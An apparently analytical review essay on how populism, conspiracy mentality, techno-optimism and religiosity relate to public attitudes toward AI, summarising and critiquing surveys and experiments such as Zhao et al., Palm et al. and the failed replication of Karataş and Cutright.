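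In the first of Thielmann and Hilbig's three studies, 397 UK residents, most of them women, answered 48 such items. Populism and conspiracy scales typically correlated at 0.52, so each accounted for about 27% of the differences in the other. The researchers then compared several statistical models of the answers. In the best one, all the items shared a common factor, but most of the scales also measured something of their own, so the two attitudes overlap but are not the same. They interpret the common factor as generalized distrust, a lasting belief that other people are untrustworthy, exploitative and self-serving.

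Christner (2022), in *Populist Attitudes and Conspiracy Beliefs*, found an even closer link (0.77) among 243 Germans, nearly nine in ten of whom were highly educated. People with less political trust tended to believe more strongly in criminal plots by governments (a correlation of −0.58) and in a cover-up of extraterrestrial life (−0.56). Disappointment with a particular government could explain the first correlation, but it is unlikely to explain the second.

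Thielmann's review essay, *On the interplay of (dis)trust, conspiracy beliefs, and populism*, cites research in which conspiratorial people were less trusting of powerful sources, such as governments and mainstream media, but not of sources with little power. They might therefore doubt an AI company's safety report but believe an anonymous post that contradicts it.

### Suspicion on the left and the right

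Left-wing populists may count bankers and billionaires among the corrupt elite, while right-wing populists may count officials, journalists and professors. Either group could also include the heads of AI companies.

Imhoff, Zimmer and colleagues, in *Conspiracy Mentality and Political Orientation across 26 countries*, analyzed surveys of 104,253 people. Conspiracy mentality was higher at both political extremes than in the center, and highest overall on the far right. Its links with political orientation were small and varied by country. It was higher on the right in Germany, France and Poland, but higher on the left in Hungary, Romania and Spain.

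An attitude that is equally common on the far left and far right, but rarer in the center, can raise distrust of AI without creating a gap between left and right. Suppose that 30% of people at each extreme and 10% in the center have a strong conspiracy mentality, and that 70% of such people worry about AI, compared with 50% of everyone else. Then 56% of people at each extreme and 52% in the center worry. A pollster who compared only left and right would find no difference and might conclude that political attitudes don't matter.

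In Christner's sample, people who wanted ordinary citizens to rule more directly were more likely to consider voting for the right-wing populist party AfD (β = 0.27), but not for the left-wing party Die Linke.

Losing elections also seems to make people more suspicious. Imhoff and colleagues found higher conspiracy mentality among supporters of parties outside government, even after controlling for how extreme their views were. If that holds in the United States, Democrats should have become more suspicious after Trump returned to office. Their falling confidence in both the government and AI companies suggests they did. Some of the recent party gap on AI could then shrink or reverse under another president.

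### Why populists did not prefer machines to politicians

Populists dislike politicians, but in one German study they were even less supportive than other people of replacing them with AI. König (2023), in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, surveyed 1,115 people from an online panel. They rated the use of AI for administrative work, for assisting political decisions, and for replacing politicians, either by making their decisions or by competing in elections. Only routine administration scored above the midpoint of the five-point scale, and support for replacing politicians was very low. Populism made no clear difference to support for the other two uses.

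Populism scales usually combine discontent with politicians and the wish for politics to carry out the people's true will as directly as possible. König measured them separately and counted only the second as populism. People who held that wish more strongly tended to be more opposed to AI politicians, but discontent with politicians had no clear link to such opposition.

This makes sense if populists mainly complain that politicians don't do what the people want. A machine that calculates the best policy wouldn't take instructions from the people either, and a populist might see the company that built it as one more elite. People who cared most about debate and the right to contest decisions opposed AI politicians even more strongly. The people most receptive to AI politicians wanted politics simply to satisfy citizens' current preferences, or were content to leave it to professionals. Surprisingly,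 people who wanted experts to govern were no keener on AI politicians than anyone else, perhaps because they had human experts in mind.

There is some evidence that discontent makes people more open to giving AI political power. People who were less satisfied with democracy were slightly more willing to see AI replace politicians. König also cites surveys by IE University in which about half of Europeans, and 65% of Spaniards in 2021, approved of giving parliamentary seats to an AI. But the question also proposed reducing the number of human members, so some respondents may have been endorsing a smaller parliament.

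König's analysis held constant how favorably people viewed AI in general, so it leaves out any opposition that comes from a general dislike of the technology. Populists could therefore still be uncomfortable with AI in a tax office. A general dislike of AI may be common among them, since the few People's Party voters in the Toronto survey were the least supportive of it.

### Experiments on conspiracy beliefs about AI

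*Suspicious of AI?* (Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies, with 1,897 people in total, on which features of AI make people suspect a plot. The studies asked whether people believe that the powerful use AI against the public, for example that governments and corporations use it to monitor individuals constantly. They also asked whether people believe that AI itself is plotting, as in the statement "AI intentionally collects human information in order to monitor and control humanity".

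Zhao and colleagues first surveyed 300 Americans. People who thought AI could operate without human help were more likely to believe in such plots (r = 0.32), while people who thought AI's interests matched those of humans were less likely to (r = −0.19). The researchers call this match of interests "interdependence", though it doesn't mean that AI depends on people. People's views of how intelligent or transparent AI is made no clear difference.

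In the three experiments that followed, participants read about a fictional AI for a shopping or banking app. Zhao and colleagues randomly varied whether the AI needed user input and whether it served users' interests or the company's. The table gives the average belief in a conspiracy involving the app, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Participants and app | Needs user input | Works without it | Serves users | Serves the company |
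|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Americans, shopping | 2.83 | 3.74 | 2.97 | 3.61 |
| 400 Americans, banking | 2.59 | 3.13 | 2.60 | 3.10 |
| 400 Americans and 397 Chinese, shopping | 2.73 | 3.43 | 2.70 | 3.45 |

The differences range from about a third to three-fifths of a standard deviation, a large effect for a short text about an imaginary app. But every average is below the midpoint of 4, so even the most suspicious groups tended to disagree that there was a plot. In the last experiment, Americans believed in plots more than Chinese participants did, but whose interests the AI served mattered much more to the Chinese participants.

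The descriptions caused these differences, but it is less certain that perceived autonomy was the reason. In the initial survey, each extra point of perceived autonomy was associated with about 0.26 points more conspiracy belief. The banking description raised perceived autonomy by 0.52 points. At that rate, conspiracy belief should have risen by about 0.14 points, but it rose by 0.54. The descriptions of autonomous AI also mentioned possible privacy invasion, which may explain much of the increase.

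Zhao and colleagues propose that people see an autonomous or self-interested AI as a threat to society and then explain the threat by imagining a plot. The data fit this account when averaged across the four studies. But the researchers never varied the threat by itself, so suspicion of a plot may also have made the AI seem more threatening.

Zhao and colleagues combined the two beliefs, which correlated at 0.78 in the survey, into one score. This may be too simple, since one of the three statistics they used to check the decision indicated a poor fit, and the beliefs concern different dangers. A person who thinks officials will use AI to oppress people needn't believe that AI can act by itself, and may consider talk of runaway machines a distraction from the people who own them. Someone who fears that AI will take control of humanity may trust the government completely. AI's autonomy should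 matter mostly to the second person, but a combined score can't show whether it does.

These studies also didn't measure conspiracy mentality, so they can't show whether conspiratorial people are warier of AI. Zhao and colleagues knew of only one earlier study that had tested this link. That personality study, which used the ATTARI-12 scale, found that conspiratorial people had more negative attitudes to AI.

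### Telling a conspiracy theory from a reasoned worry

A conspiracy theory involves a secret, coordinated and malicious plan. Many items that researchers use to measure conspiracy beliefs about AI leave out at least one of these elements. For example, governments and companies do use AI to monitor people, so a civil liberties lawyer could agree with the item about constant monitoring based on court records. In the experiments, telling participants that an app served its developer gave them a reason to suspect it of misusing their data.

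The problem is worse in the Artificial Intelligence Conspiracy Beliefs Scale, which Lin, Brailovskaia and colleagues developed with 788 mostly young people in Turkey (*Dark Future*, 2025). Their original pool of items included "AI systems will surpass human intelligence and eventually become capable of ruling humans". This forecast about catastrophic AI risk may be wrong, but it involves no plot, and many AI researchers discuss the possibility openly.

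Two of their results suggest that the final 30-item scale also measures ordinary worry. Scores correlated more strongly with anxiety about AI replacing jobs (0.65) than with belief in unrelated conspiracies (0.51). People with graduate education also scored higher than those who had finished only high school (3.75 compared with 3.51 on a five-point scale), but Imhoff and colleagues found that conspiracy mentality was higher among less educated people. The reversal might reflect differences between the countries studied, or educated people's greater familiarity with published warnings about AI.

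Removing AI from the questions solves only part of the problem, because general questions can also pick up reasonable distrust of authority. *The Generic Conspiracist Beliefs Scale-5* describes a single-item measure of whether people think the authorities' official version of events "very often hides the truth", and a historian might agree because of what governments said about the Vietnam War. Thielmann and Hilbig note that some conspiracy theories, such as the one about Watergate, turn out to be true, and Thielmann adds that liberal political theorists have long regarded some distrust of power as a safeguard.

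Survey designers could separate reasoned distrust from conspiracy belief by asking whether AI companies put profit before safety, whether they conceal known dangers, and whether they do so as part of a joint plan to control the public. A person with reasoned doubts might agree with the first two and reject the last. Researchers could also test how people respond to evidence, such as an independent audit that clears a company. A reasonable skeptic should become somewhat less suspicious, while a committed conspiracy theorist might conclude that the auditor was part of the plot.

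The safest measure of conspiracy mentality for predicting AI concern is a general one that doesn't mention any technology, such as the one Imhoff and colleagues used, because it doesn't overlap with the measure of AI concern.

### Whether a political movement could use anti-AI feeling

A 2026 blog post, *Artificial Debates*, argues that a populist backlash against AI is bound to come. It points out that people dislike AI companies, expect the rich to gain most, and want regulation they don't believe they will get. It predicts that a politician will promise to ban AI, because a ban is easier to campaign on than a careful program of regulation. The post cites a UK survey in which two heavily worried groups, the "Alarmed Populists" and the "Disengaged Traditionalists", made up 45% of the population. It also argues that few people would defend AI, because few have heard a positive case for building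 it.

Some polling supports the idea that such a movement could draw on both left and right. Diffusion's *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) drew on a survey of 2,911 UK adults and five focus groups. Of the ways of presenting AI regulation it tested, only reining in the power of technology billionaires appealed to both Green voters and supporters of the right-wing populist party Reform. A majority of Reform voters preferred this to a pro-business message. In the United States, the Institute for Family Studies polled voters three times between June and November 2025 and found strong opposition in both parties to preemption, a proposal to stop states from making their own AI laws. Opposition to local data centers also grew in both parties in the Annenberg surveys.

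But people can dislike AI without caring enough to vote on it. In late 2025, the Associated Press and NORC asked Americans to name five government priorities for 2026, and only 3% mentioned technology, AI or social media. In a survey by the polling group Navigator, 7% of voters named AI as a top-five issue. *What the public really thinks about AI*, which reports both results, also cites a Gallup finding that 79% of Americans thought it important for their country to have the world's most advanced AI. A politician who promised a ban would have to win over many of those people. Concern has risen on some questions since then, so the late 2025 figures may understate how much AI matters to voters now.

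Party loyalties are another obstacle, because a movement that began with one party's supporters might put off the other's, however much both distrust AI companies. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes research in which voters' preferred responses to AI, such as paying for retraining or restricting the technology, already matched their party preferences. There were also wide party gaps in the September 2026 polls.

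The most suspicious people may also be hard to organize. Thielmann cites an experiment in which reading about government conspiracies made people less inclined to take part in politics.

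## Technology optimism and the wish to speed AI up

Suspicion of powerful people helps explain who dislikes AI, but people without that suspicion aren't necessarily enthusiastic about AI. Enthusiasm takes at least three forms. Techno-optimists believe that new technology in general makes life better and solves more problems than it creates. Some people expect benefits from AI in particular. Accelerationists want AI development to go faster and with few restraints.

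A person can hold one of these attitudes without the others. A doctor may expect AI to find new drugs and still want years of testing before patients take them. A retired engineer who loves gadgets may expect AI to be of little use. In the Toronto survey, conservatives tended to be more optimistic than other people about AI but not about technology in general. People can also like technology and have misgivings about it. In a 2020 survey of 2,700 U.S. adults by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2022), respondents were generally comfortable with and excited about technology, yet 78.4% agreed that "we often become too dependent on technology".

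### Accelerationism in Silicon Valley and among the public

In May 2022 the pseudonymous Twitter user Beff Jezos announced a movement called "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The name comes from an older political ideology. According to *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI* (2025), e/acc's adherents see unrestricted progress in AI as a solution to humanity's problems. They oppose "doomers" and "decelerationists", who want slow, cautious development.

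In early 2025 the research organization Rethink Priorities asked 2,818 U.S. adults about several positions on AI, including the view that we should speed up its development to gain the benefits instead of focusing on risks. On a scale from −3 to +3, the average answer was −0.3, compared with 1.2 for a statement that AI poses significant danger. People who favored acceleration tended to worry less about AI and to agree less with the statements about its risks.

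Some group averages suggest that support for accelerating AI is not simply the opposite of worry about it. Asian American adults were more worried about AI than white adults, yet they leaned slightly toward acceleration, as did 18- to 24-year-olds. Independents fell between Republicans and Democrats on the risk statements but disliked acceleration about as much as Democrats did. Because these are averages, the Asian Americans who worried may not be the same people who favored acceleration.

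The Institute for Family Studies tested accelerationist views more directly by showing American voters quotations without the speakers' names. Voters split almost evenly, with 32% agreeing and 31% disagreeing, on the investor Marc Andreessen's statement that AI is possibly the best thing our civilization has ever created and that developing it is "a moral obligation". They were more favorable to a statement by David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, about cutting red tape so that American companies win (35% to 21%), and to one in which OpenAI's Sam Altman expected enormous gains from faster scientific progress (38% to 18%). Altman predicted benefits without calling for fewer restraints, and far fewer voters disagreed with his statement than with Andreessen's. The most popular quotation, with 60% agreeing, was Pope Leo XIV's call for the builders of AI to cultivate moral discernment, which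 few people would oppose.

People's answers about the speed of AI development depend on the alternative they are offered. In January 2024, after hearing a reason for each side, 47% of Americans leaned toward slowing AI development and 24% toward speeding it up, and only 10% were fully in favor of speed (Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up*). But in a survey that the technology think tank ITIF (2024) published that May, 43% preferred staying at the frontier and 35% preferred responsible development. Some people who dislike speed may accept it if it keeps them ahead.

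A sizable minority therefore agrees with accelerationist statements, but these surveys don't show that accelerationism is a distinct attitude. Someone who agreed with Sacks, for example, may simply have wanted the United States to win. To show that the attitude is distinct, researchers would need to ask about speed, rules and the duty to build AI, and find that the answers correlate with each other and differ from ordinary optimism.

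### Precaution and the freedom to innovate

*Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, by Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, tested whether such attitudes predict AI concern. In May 2024 they surveyed 1,330 U.S. adults from a commercial online panel, matched to the census on age, gender, education, region and race. They measured concern as each person's average worry about eight possible outcomes, on a scale from 1 to 7, and the mean score was 4.45.

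They used one question for each of three outlooks:

- Freedom to innovate: whether Silicon Valley's innovators should be free to make progress "while thinking and planning intelligently for any collateral effects of AI".
- Precaution: whether scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before they release more AI applications.
- Faith in science: whether science "enables us to overcome almost any problem" or replaces old problems with new ones. Palm and colleagues call this trust in science, but it is closer to techno-optimism than to trust in scientists.

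The table shows how many points each outcome changes for each one-point rise in the predictor, with the other predictors, party, religiosity and demographics held fixed. All the outcomes use seven-point scales.

| Predictor | AI concern | Support for developing AI | Belief that benefits outweigh risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to innovate | −0.17 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Precaution | 0.22 | −0.07 | −0.16 |
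| Faith in science | −0.17 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Use of an AI writing tool | −0.26 | 0.86 | 0.65 |

(The paper describes use as a five-step measure of frequency, but the standard errors suggest that the model compared users with non-users.)

People who strongly agreed with the innovation statement were about 1.0 point less concerned than people who strongly disagreed, and 2.3 points more supportive of developing AI. People who strongly agreed with the precaution statement were 1.3 points more concerned than those who strongly disagreed, but only 0.4 points less supportive. Many people who want scientists to be careful therefore seem to worry about AI without opposing it. A person can also agree with both statements, wanting innovators to be free but expecting them to understand the dangers first. Party had no clear link to concern in this model.

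Palm and colleagues don't report how much of the variation in concern their model explains. Their fit statistics imply that its predictions were typically off by about 1.3 points, which is more than the difference in concern between people at opposite ends of the innovation question.

### When the predictor nearly restates the outcome

The innovation and precaution statements both mention AI. Someone who wants Silicon Valley to be free to work on AI has come close to saying that she supports developing it, so a strong link between the two answers is unsurprising. The technology-skepticism scale that O'Shaughnessy and colleagues used has a similar problem.

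The science question doesn't mention AI, so it offers a rough check on the overlap. It predicted support for development less strongly than the innovation statement did (0.22 compared with 0.38) but predicted concern equally strongly (−0.17 for both). The overlap therefore probably inflates the link with support more than the link with concern.

Researchers can reduce the problem by asking only about technology in general, and can then test how much worse their predictions become without that question. Flanders and Nungsari did both with the World Values Survey. Their model's success at distinguishing people who called AI good from those who called it bad was 76.9%. It fell only to 74.7% when they removed their best predictor, the question about whether science and technology make the world better, and to 74.6% when they also removed the related science questions.

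This small loss understates how much optimism would predict on its own, because the model could still use education, openness to expert decision-making and other answers that go with optimism. Another of their results gives a better estimate. In a group of ten mostly secular countries, including Sweden and the United States, people one standard deviation more optimistic about science were 14.3 percentage points more likely to call AI good. This is equivalent to a β of about 0.29, so optimism alone would explain about 8% of the differences between people, slightly more than the widest American party gaps do. In ten other countries, including Kenya and Peru, the difference was 8.0 points, or a β of about 0.16.

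Flanders and Nungsari argue that the link between faith in science and a favorable view of AI is not a tautology, because AI raises particular questions about surveillance, jobs and handing decisions to machines. Results from Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco support their argument. This group of countries had the least faith in science but the highest share of people calling AI good (65.7% of those who chose good or bad), and within the group the two answers were not clearly related. That pattern would be hard to explain if the questions measured the same thing, although relatively many people in these countries had not heard of AI.

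General questions don't remove the problem completely. People who answer a question about technology in 2024 or 2025 may be thinking of AI, so a dislike of AI could lower their opinion of technology. A stronger test would measure people's techno-optimism before they form a view of AI and then follow them over time.

### Hope and worry together

*The Mediating Role of AI Ethics Awareness* found a correlation of −0.32 between positive and negative attitudes toward AI among 765 Saudi nursing students, so each attitude accounted for only about 10% of the differences in the other. If hope and worry were opposite ends of one scale, the correlation would be close to −1, apart from measurement error.

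Positive and negative attitudes toward AI can also move in the same direction. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for over a year. Between the second and third surveys, their positive attitudes fell from 3.90 to 3.65 and their negative attitudes from 3.54 to 3.17. Perhaps AI had become too ordinary to provoke strong feelings. Their stated motivation for using AI also fell, so some may have become less inclined to agree with survey statements.

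Young Americans were both more hopeful and more worried about AI than older adults in a poll described in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*. Among adults under 30, 45% thought broad economic gains from AI were likely, and 60% worried that it would replace jobs they rely on. Young workers have more years ahead in which they could benefit from a richer economy or lose a job.

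People's thoughts about AI can also be more favorable than their feelings. Gnambs, Stein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,098 adults from a German probability panel for *Attitudes, experiences, and usage intentions of artificial intelligence*. On a scale from 0 to 4, responses averaged 2.81 for statements about what people thought of AI, 2.33 for how they felt about it and 2.29 for how they would act. Surveys about whether AI is useful will therefore find more optimists than surveys about whether people feel good about it.

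### Believing that AI is powerful

Optimists often have great faith in what AI can do, and so do many people who fear it. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) studied this faith through people's choices instead of their opinions. Participants could take two boxes or only the second. The first always contained $1. The second contained $3 if an AI had predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted both. The prediction was already final when participants chose, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only the second.

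In the first of four studies, 41% of participants gave up a guaranteed dollar when they thought an AI had made the prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel decided the outcome. In the second study, the shares were 42–45% and 15%. No AI had made any predictions. Naito and Shirado conclude that over 40% of participants treated AI as an authority on their own behavior. That estimate is probably too high, because some people gave up the dollar even when they knew the outcome was random. Believing that an AI had made the prediction raised the share by 15 percentage points in the first study and by 27 to 30 in the second.

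People who knew more about AI were more likely to give up the dollar, but people who liked AI were not. The result for liking comes from a small sample and could miss a modest link, but it suggests that believing AI is powerful is different from welcoming it. Someone who thinks AI can predict her choices could find that exciting or alarming. People also deferred to human experts. In hypothetical versions of the task, such as a decision about a job interview, predictions by human experts had a somewhat larger effect than predictions by AI.

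### Whether using AI makes people optimistic

In Palm and colleagues' survey, AI users were less concerned about AI than non-users and much more supportive of developing it. But people choose whether to use AI. The Next Web (2026) reports that 51% of U.S. adults don't use chatbots, and that 60% of non-users say they aren't interested. If enthusiasts are more likely to try chatbots, users would be more positive even without chatbots changing anyone's mind.

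Experiments can separate the two explanations. For *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia gave 1,041 working-age British adults three tasks in July 2023: improving an email, judging two arguments and answering questions about a difficult text. They randomly encouraged about half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. The encouraged group became more likely to see AI as beneficial to themselves and society, and less likely to see it as a threat to humanity or to want government limits on it. They were no more afraid for their own jobs. However, everyone in the study already had a ChatGPT account, so it can't show how people who avoid AI would react.

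A smaller experiment in April 2023 found a narrower effect. In *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned some of 220 people to have a short conversation with a chatbot. Those who had the conversation feared the chatbot less afterward, and also feared AI less in familiar areas such as medicine. Their fear of more speculative uses and their hopes for AI's effect on society didn't change. The study may have been too small to detect modest changes, or people may be persuaded more by completing useful work with AI than by chatting with it.

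Surveys that question the same people more than once suggest that using AI mostly helps the undecided form an opinion. *ChatGPT Use Reduces Uncertainty on Healthcare AI* compares responses from before and after ChatGPT's release. People who were undecided about AI in healthcare were more likely to come to see benefits if they tried ChatGPT, although the public overall became more cautious. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, people reported growing more dependent on AI while their positive attitudes declined, so relying on AI doesn't necessarily make people like it more.

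The German survey is also evidence against a simple link between experience and approval. People had the least experience with AI in healthcare, but they viewed it more favorably there than at work or in education. Gnambs and colleagues suggest that employees may view AI at work less favorably because they often can't refuse it.

Even if using AI reduces worry, wider use might lower national concern only slightly, and bad news about AI could easily outweigh the effect. If the entire 0.26-point difference between users and non-users in the American survey came from using AI, and another 30% of adults became users, average concern would fall by 0.30 × 0.26, or about 0.08 points on a seven-point scale.

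## Religiosity and the objection to playing God

Techno-optimists judge a technology mainly by what it achieves, but a religious person may accept that AI works well and still think that people have no right to build it, or that some jobs should never go to a machine. Researchers measure religiosity by asking people how religious they are or how often they pray and attend services. In several surveys, people who are more religious worry more about AI, but in others they are more willing to take its advice.

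### Five routes from religion to views on AI

Religion could affect people's views on AI in at least five ways, and each predicts something different.

| Route | The person's reasoning | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| God's image | God made humans, and only humans, in his image | Objections to AI that seems to have a mind, but not to a spam filter |
| Playing God | Some acts, such as creating life, belong to God alone | Objections to building advanced AI even if it is safe, and also to cloning and gene editing |
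| Traditional morality | New technology upsets families and customs | Worry about social effects, such as children befriending chatbots |
| Guidance from clergy | Religious leaders know what is right | Differences between churches, and changes of opinion after leaders speak |
| Group identity | The people behind AI are hostile to believers | More distrust among people who identify strongly with their faith, whatever its doctrine |

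Even the first of these beliefs needn't make someone fear AI, because theologians disagree about what God's image consists of. If it is the ability to reason, a machine that reasons better than people is a serious challenge, but if it is a relationship with God, nothing a machine can do will threaten it.

The objections are not exclusively religious, since an atheist may also dislike "interfering with nature" or believe that humans are unique. Religious Americans are often conservative, so a study of traditional morality or group identity may partly measure conservatism.

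### Anxiety in Chile and perceived threat in the United States

*God or the Machine?* (2026) reports two surveys, one of them designed to test several of these routes. The first measured anxiety about AI in a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans. The second measured how much 411 religious Americans saw AI as a threat, and it measured religiosity in more detail than the first. In both surveys, more religious respondents had more negative attitudes toward AI.

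The American survey also tested three possible mediators of the link between religiosity and dislike of AI: moral progressivism, belief that God created humans in his image, and aversion to playing God. The paper concludes that social identity and moral attitudes toward interfering with nature may shape this link. Aversion to playing God fits that conclusion best. The paper's term "social identity" may include moral progressivism, since people's views on moral change often show which side of a cultural divide they are on. The conclusion doesn't mention being created in God's image, so the study doesn't clearly support that explanation.

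This doesn't rule out the belief that God made humans in his image as an explanation. Most religious Americans may hold that belief, and a belief that nearly everyone in a sample shares can't explain why some of them fear AI more than others. A sample that included atheists would be a better test. The problem with aversion to playing God is that it is already close to an opinion on AI. The data are also cross-sectional, so they can't show whether the aversion came before the fear. People who come to fear AI may start describing it as playing God.

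The 2024 American survey in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* supports a link between religiosity and worry about AI, but not between religiosity and opposition to it. Concern rose by 0.08 points for each step up a seven-point scale of religiosity, so very religious people were about half a point more concerned than people who were not religious at all. Religiosity had no clear link with support for developing AI (−0.01) or with the belief that its benefits outweigh its risks (0.01). These estimates exclude any effect religion has by making people more cautious about science in general.

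### Why religious people ask chatbots for moral advice

Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, found that religious people were more open to involving AI in moral questions, the opposite of what might be expected if they find AI threatening. They ran two preregistered studies, meaning they published their hypotheses and plans before collecting data. They recruited 348 Americans in March 2025 and 347 in September 2025 from an online panel, balancing each sample by age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation.

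Participants said how often they sought moral advice from an AI chatbot, from never to at least once a day. People who called themselves more religious sought it more often (r = 0.21 and 0.27). How often people prayed and attended services was more strongly linked to advice seeking (0.31 and 0.33) and explained about 10% of the differences in it. The link remained after controls for age, education, income, social status and political orientation.

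Zheng and colleagues then tested why. Religions encourage people to consult clergy, scripture and one another about right and wrong, so believers may be in the habit of seeking moral advice. The researchers measured this habit by averaging how often people sought moral advice from 13 sources that were neither religious nor AI. In a model with several mediators, the habit accounted for about 72% of the link in the first study and 45% in the second. Seeing chatbots as trusted moral authorities accounted for another 21% and 23%.

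Other plausible explanations did not account for the link. Religious people were more likely to believe that moral questions have objectively right answers, but that belief didn't predict asking a chatbot. They scored no higher than other people on either of two scales of intellectual humility. In the second study, they were somewhat more likely to see chatbots as humanlike and more likely to defer to authority. Each of these tendencies seemed to explain part of the link when tested alone, but neither did once the model included the habit of asking for advice and the view of chatbots as authorities.

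However, the main mediator is very close to the outcome, because someone who often asks friends, relatives and others for moral advice is almost by definition more likely to ask a chatbot too. People also reported prayer, advice from others and advice from AI on the same seven-point frequency scale, and some may have chosen high frequencies for all three. The evidence on authority is not fully consistent. In the second study, religious behavior no longer clearly predicted seeing chatbots as authorities once the researchers controlled for demographics and politics (b = 0.07, p = 0.18).

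These studies measured willingness to use AI for one purpose, not concern about it.

### Experiments that reminded people of God

Surveys can't show whether religious belief itself makes people more open to AI. Karataş and Cutright (2023), in *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, tried to test this with eight preregistered experiments on 2,462 people. They prompted some participants to think about God, then asked all of them to consider recommendations from humans or AI on choices ranging from food and entertainment to mutual funds and dental procedures. Those prompted to think about God relied less on human recommenders and were more willing to consider the AI's suggestions.

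Karataş and Cutright think this happens because thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans make mistakes. This weakens people's usual preference for human advisers. The researchers also tested whether people accept AI because it seems as mysterious as God, and found no support for that. They say data on the use of automated financial advisers by 53,563 people in 21 countries corroborate the experiments. Those data are not experimental, so other differences between people or countries could account for the pattern.

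The experimental effect has not replicated well. In *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) closely repeated the five original online experiments. FORRT's catalog of replications records the attempt as a failure in its entry *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*. In four of the five experiments, the effects were correlations of 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00. The largest of these would explain only 0.09% of the differences between people.

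Moore and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't repeat the other three experiments and can't say why the results differ. In *Reply to Moore et al*, Karataş and Cutright (2024) suggest that the effect may depend on how well participants follow the instructions and what they already think of AI. But an effect that disappears when other researchers closely repeat the procedure is unlikely to explain much about how religious people react to AI in daily life.

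A related finding, that reminders of God lead people to take more risks, also failed to replicate in two large studies with 1,104 people in total, reported in *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* A small study in Japan, *How Thinking About God Transforms Self Recognition and AI Preferences*, found that writing about God made people feel smaller. That supports the first step of Karataş and Cutright's explanation, but people can feel small without preferring a machine's advice.

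The failed replications don't undermine the surveys by Zheng and colleagues, because a few minutes of thinking about God is very different from years of prayer and churchgoing. The two lines of research also propose different explanations.

### AI that might have feelings

Objections to playing God should be strongest when the AI is more than a tool. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked about AI that could perceive and feel from its own point of view, including feeling pleasure and pain. In May 2024 they surveyed 825 US adults, chosen to represent the country, and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences.

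The public was warier of AI with subjective experience than researchers were. Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build such systems, compared with 17% of researchers. While 31% of the public agreed that governments should ban them, 41% disagreed, as did 66% of researchers. Most of the public (59%) thought that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it.

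More religious members of the public were more supportive of bans on AI with subjective experience and of regulating it now. This held after controls for age, gender, left-right identity and use of generative AI, so conservatism is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Religiosity did not clearly predict when people expected AI to have subjective experience, so expecting it sooner doesn't seem to explain religious people's support for bans. Objections to playing God would produce this pattern, but the survey didn't measure them.

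Among AI researchers, by contrast, those who were more religious were more likely to agree that governments should *encourage* the development and use of such systems. They were also slightly less likely to agree that these systems should receive the same respect and treatment as people. Someone who regards even a feeling machine as a tool could consistently hold both views.

The contrast may exist because believers who think it wrong to create minds avoid careers in AI. Nationality may also explain it, since authors at AI conferences come from many countries, and the religious ones may be more likely to come from places where people view AI favorably.

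Chance is a third possible explanation. Dreksler and colleagues call these analyses exploratory and didn't adjust for the number of tests. They tested 14 statements about governance and risk in two groups of respondents, which makes 28 tests for religiosity alone. At the usual 5% threshold, one or two would be significant even if religiosity had no influence. Each person rated only seven of the statements, so only about 250 researchers rated the one on encouragement. The result for the public is more believable because the results for bans and regulation are in the same direction.

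### Tool, adviser or created mind

The surveys don't contradict one another, because the same devout person could ask a chatbot whether to forgive someone, worry about robots teaching children to read, and want Congress to ban machines that can suffer.

Religious people may react differently depending on what the AI is, which could reconcile the findings. They might have no special objection to AI as a tool, welcome it as one more adviser, and reject it as a created mind. If so, aversion to playing God should predict opposition to conscious AI much better than it predicts opposition to software that reads X-rays.

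The kind of response measured could matter instead. Many Americans worry about AI but are willing to use it, and religious people may likewise worry more about every kind of AI without using it less. The existing studies can't separate the two explanations, because the study about advisers measured how often people use AI, while the study about created minds measured support for bans. No study seems to have measured the same people's worry about each kind of AI, willingness to use it and support for banning it.

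The concern scale in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* has eight items, including fake election recordings, job loss, robots as caregivers for the elderly and robots that become conscious. A religious person could reach a higher average by worrying slightly more about everything, or by worrying far more about robot caregivers and conscious robots. Separate results for each item would help distinguish a religious objection to humanlike machines from general unease.

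### Whether automation weakens religion

People's views on AI could also affect how religious they are. Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, argue that people turn to religion partly for practical help. They pray when they are ill or short of money, and may pray less if technology seems able to solve these problems. Jackson and colleagues think AI and robots are more likely to have this effect than earlier inventions because people credit them with almost supernatural abilities. After a day-long seminar on AI, for example, 76 business executives tended to believe that automation lets humans "break" laws of nature.

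Their broadest test used survey answers from over two million people in 68 countries from 2006 to 2019. Religiosity fell by about 3% per decade in countries with many industrial robots but barely changed in countries with few. The pattern was similar across 110 American metropolitan areas. Both analyses controlled for income or national wealth, and the international one also for access to electricity and mobile phones. In New Zealand and Indonesia, the researchers followed individuals and found that exposure to AI at work was associated with declining religiosity.

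If using AI makes people less religious and more comfortable with AI, religious people will look more worried by comparison, even if religion has no influence on worry. But a decline of 3% per decade is probably too slow to explain much of the link that surveys find at a single point in time. The international figures are also for factory robots rather than chatbots, and factories bring other changes to a region. This process also could not explain Zheng and colleagues' finding that the people who turned to AI most often for moral advice were more religious.

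### Differences between faiths and countries

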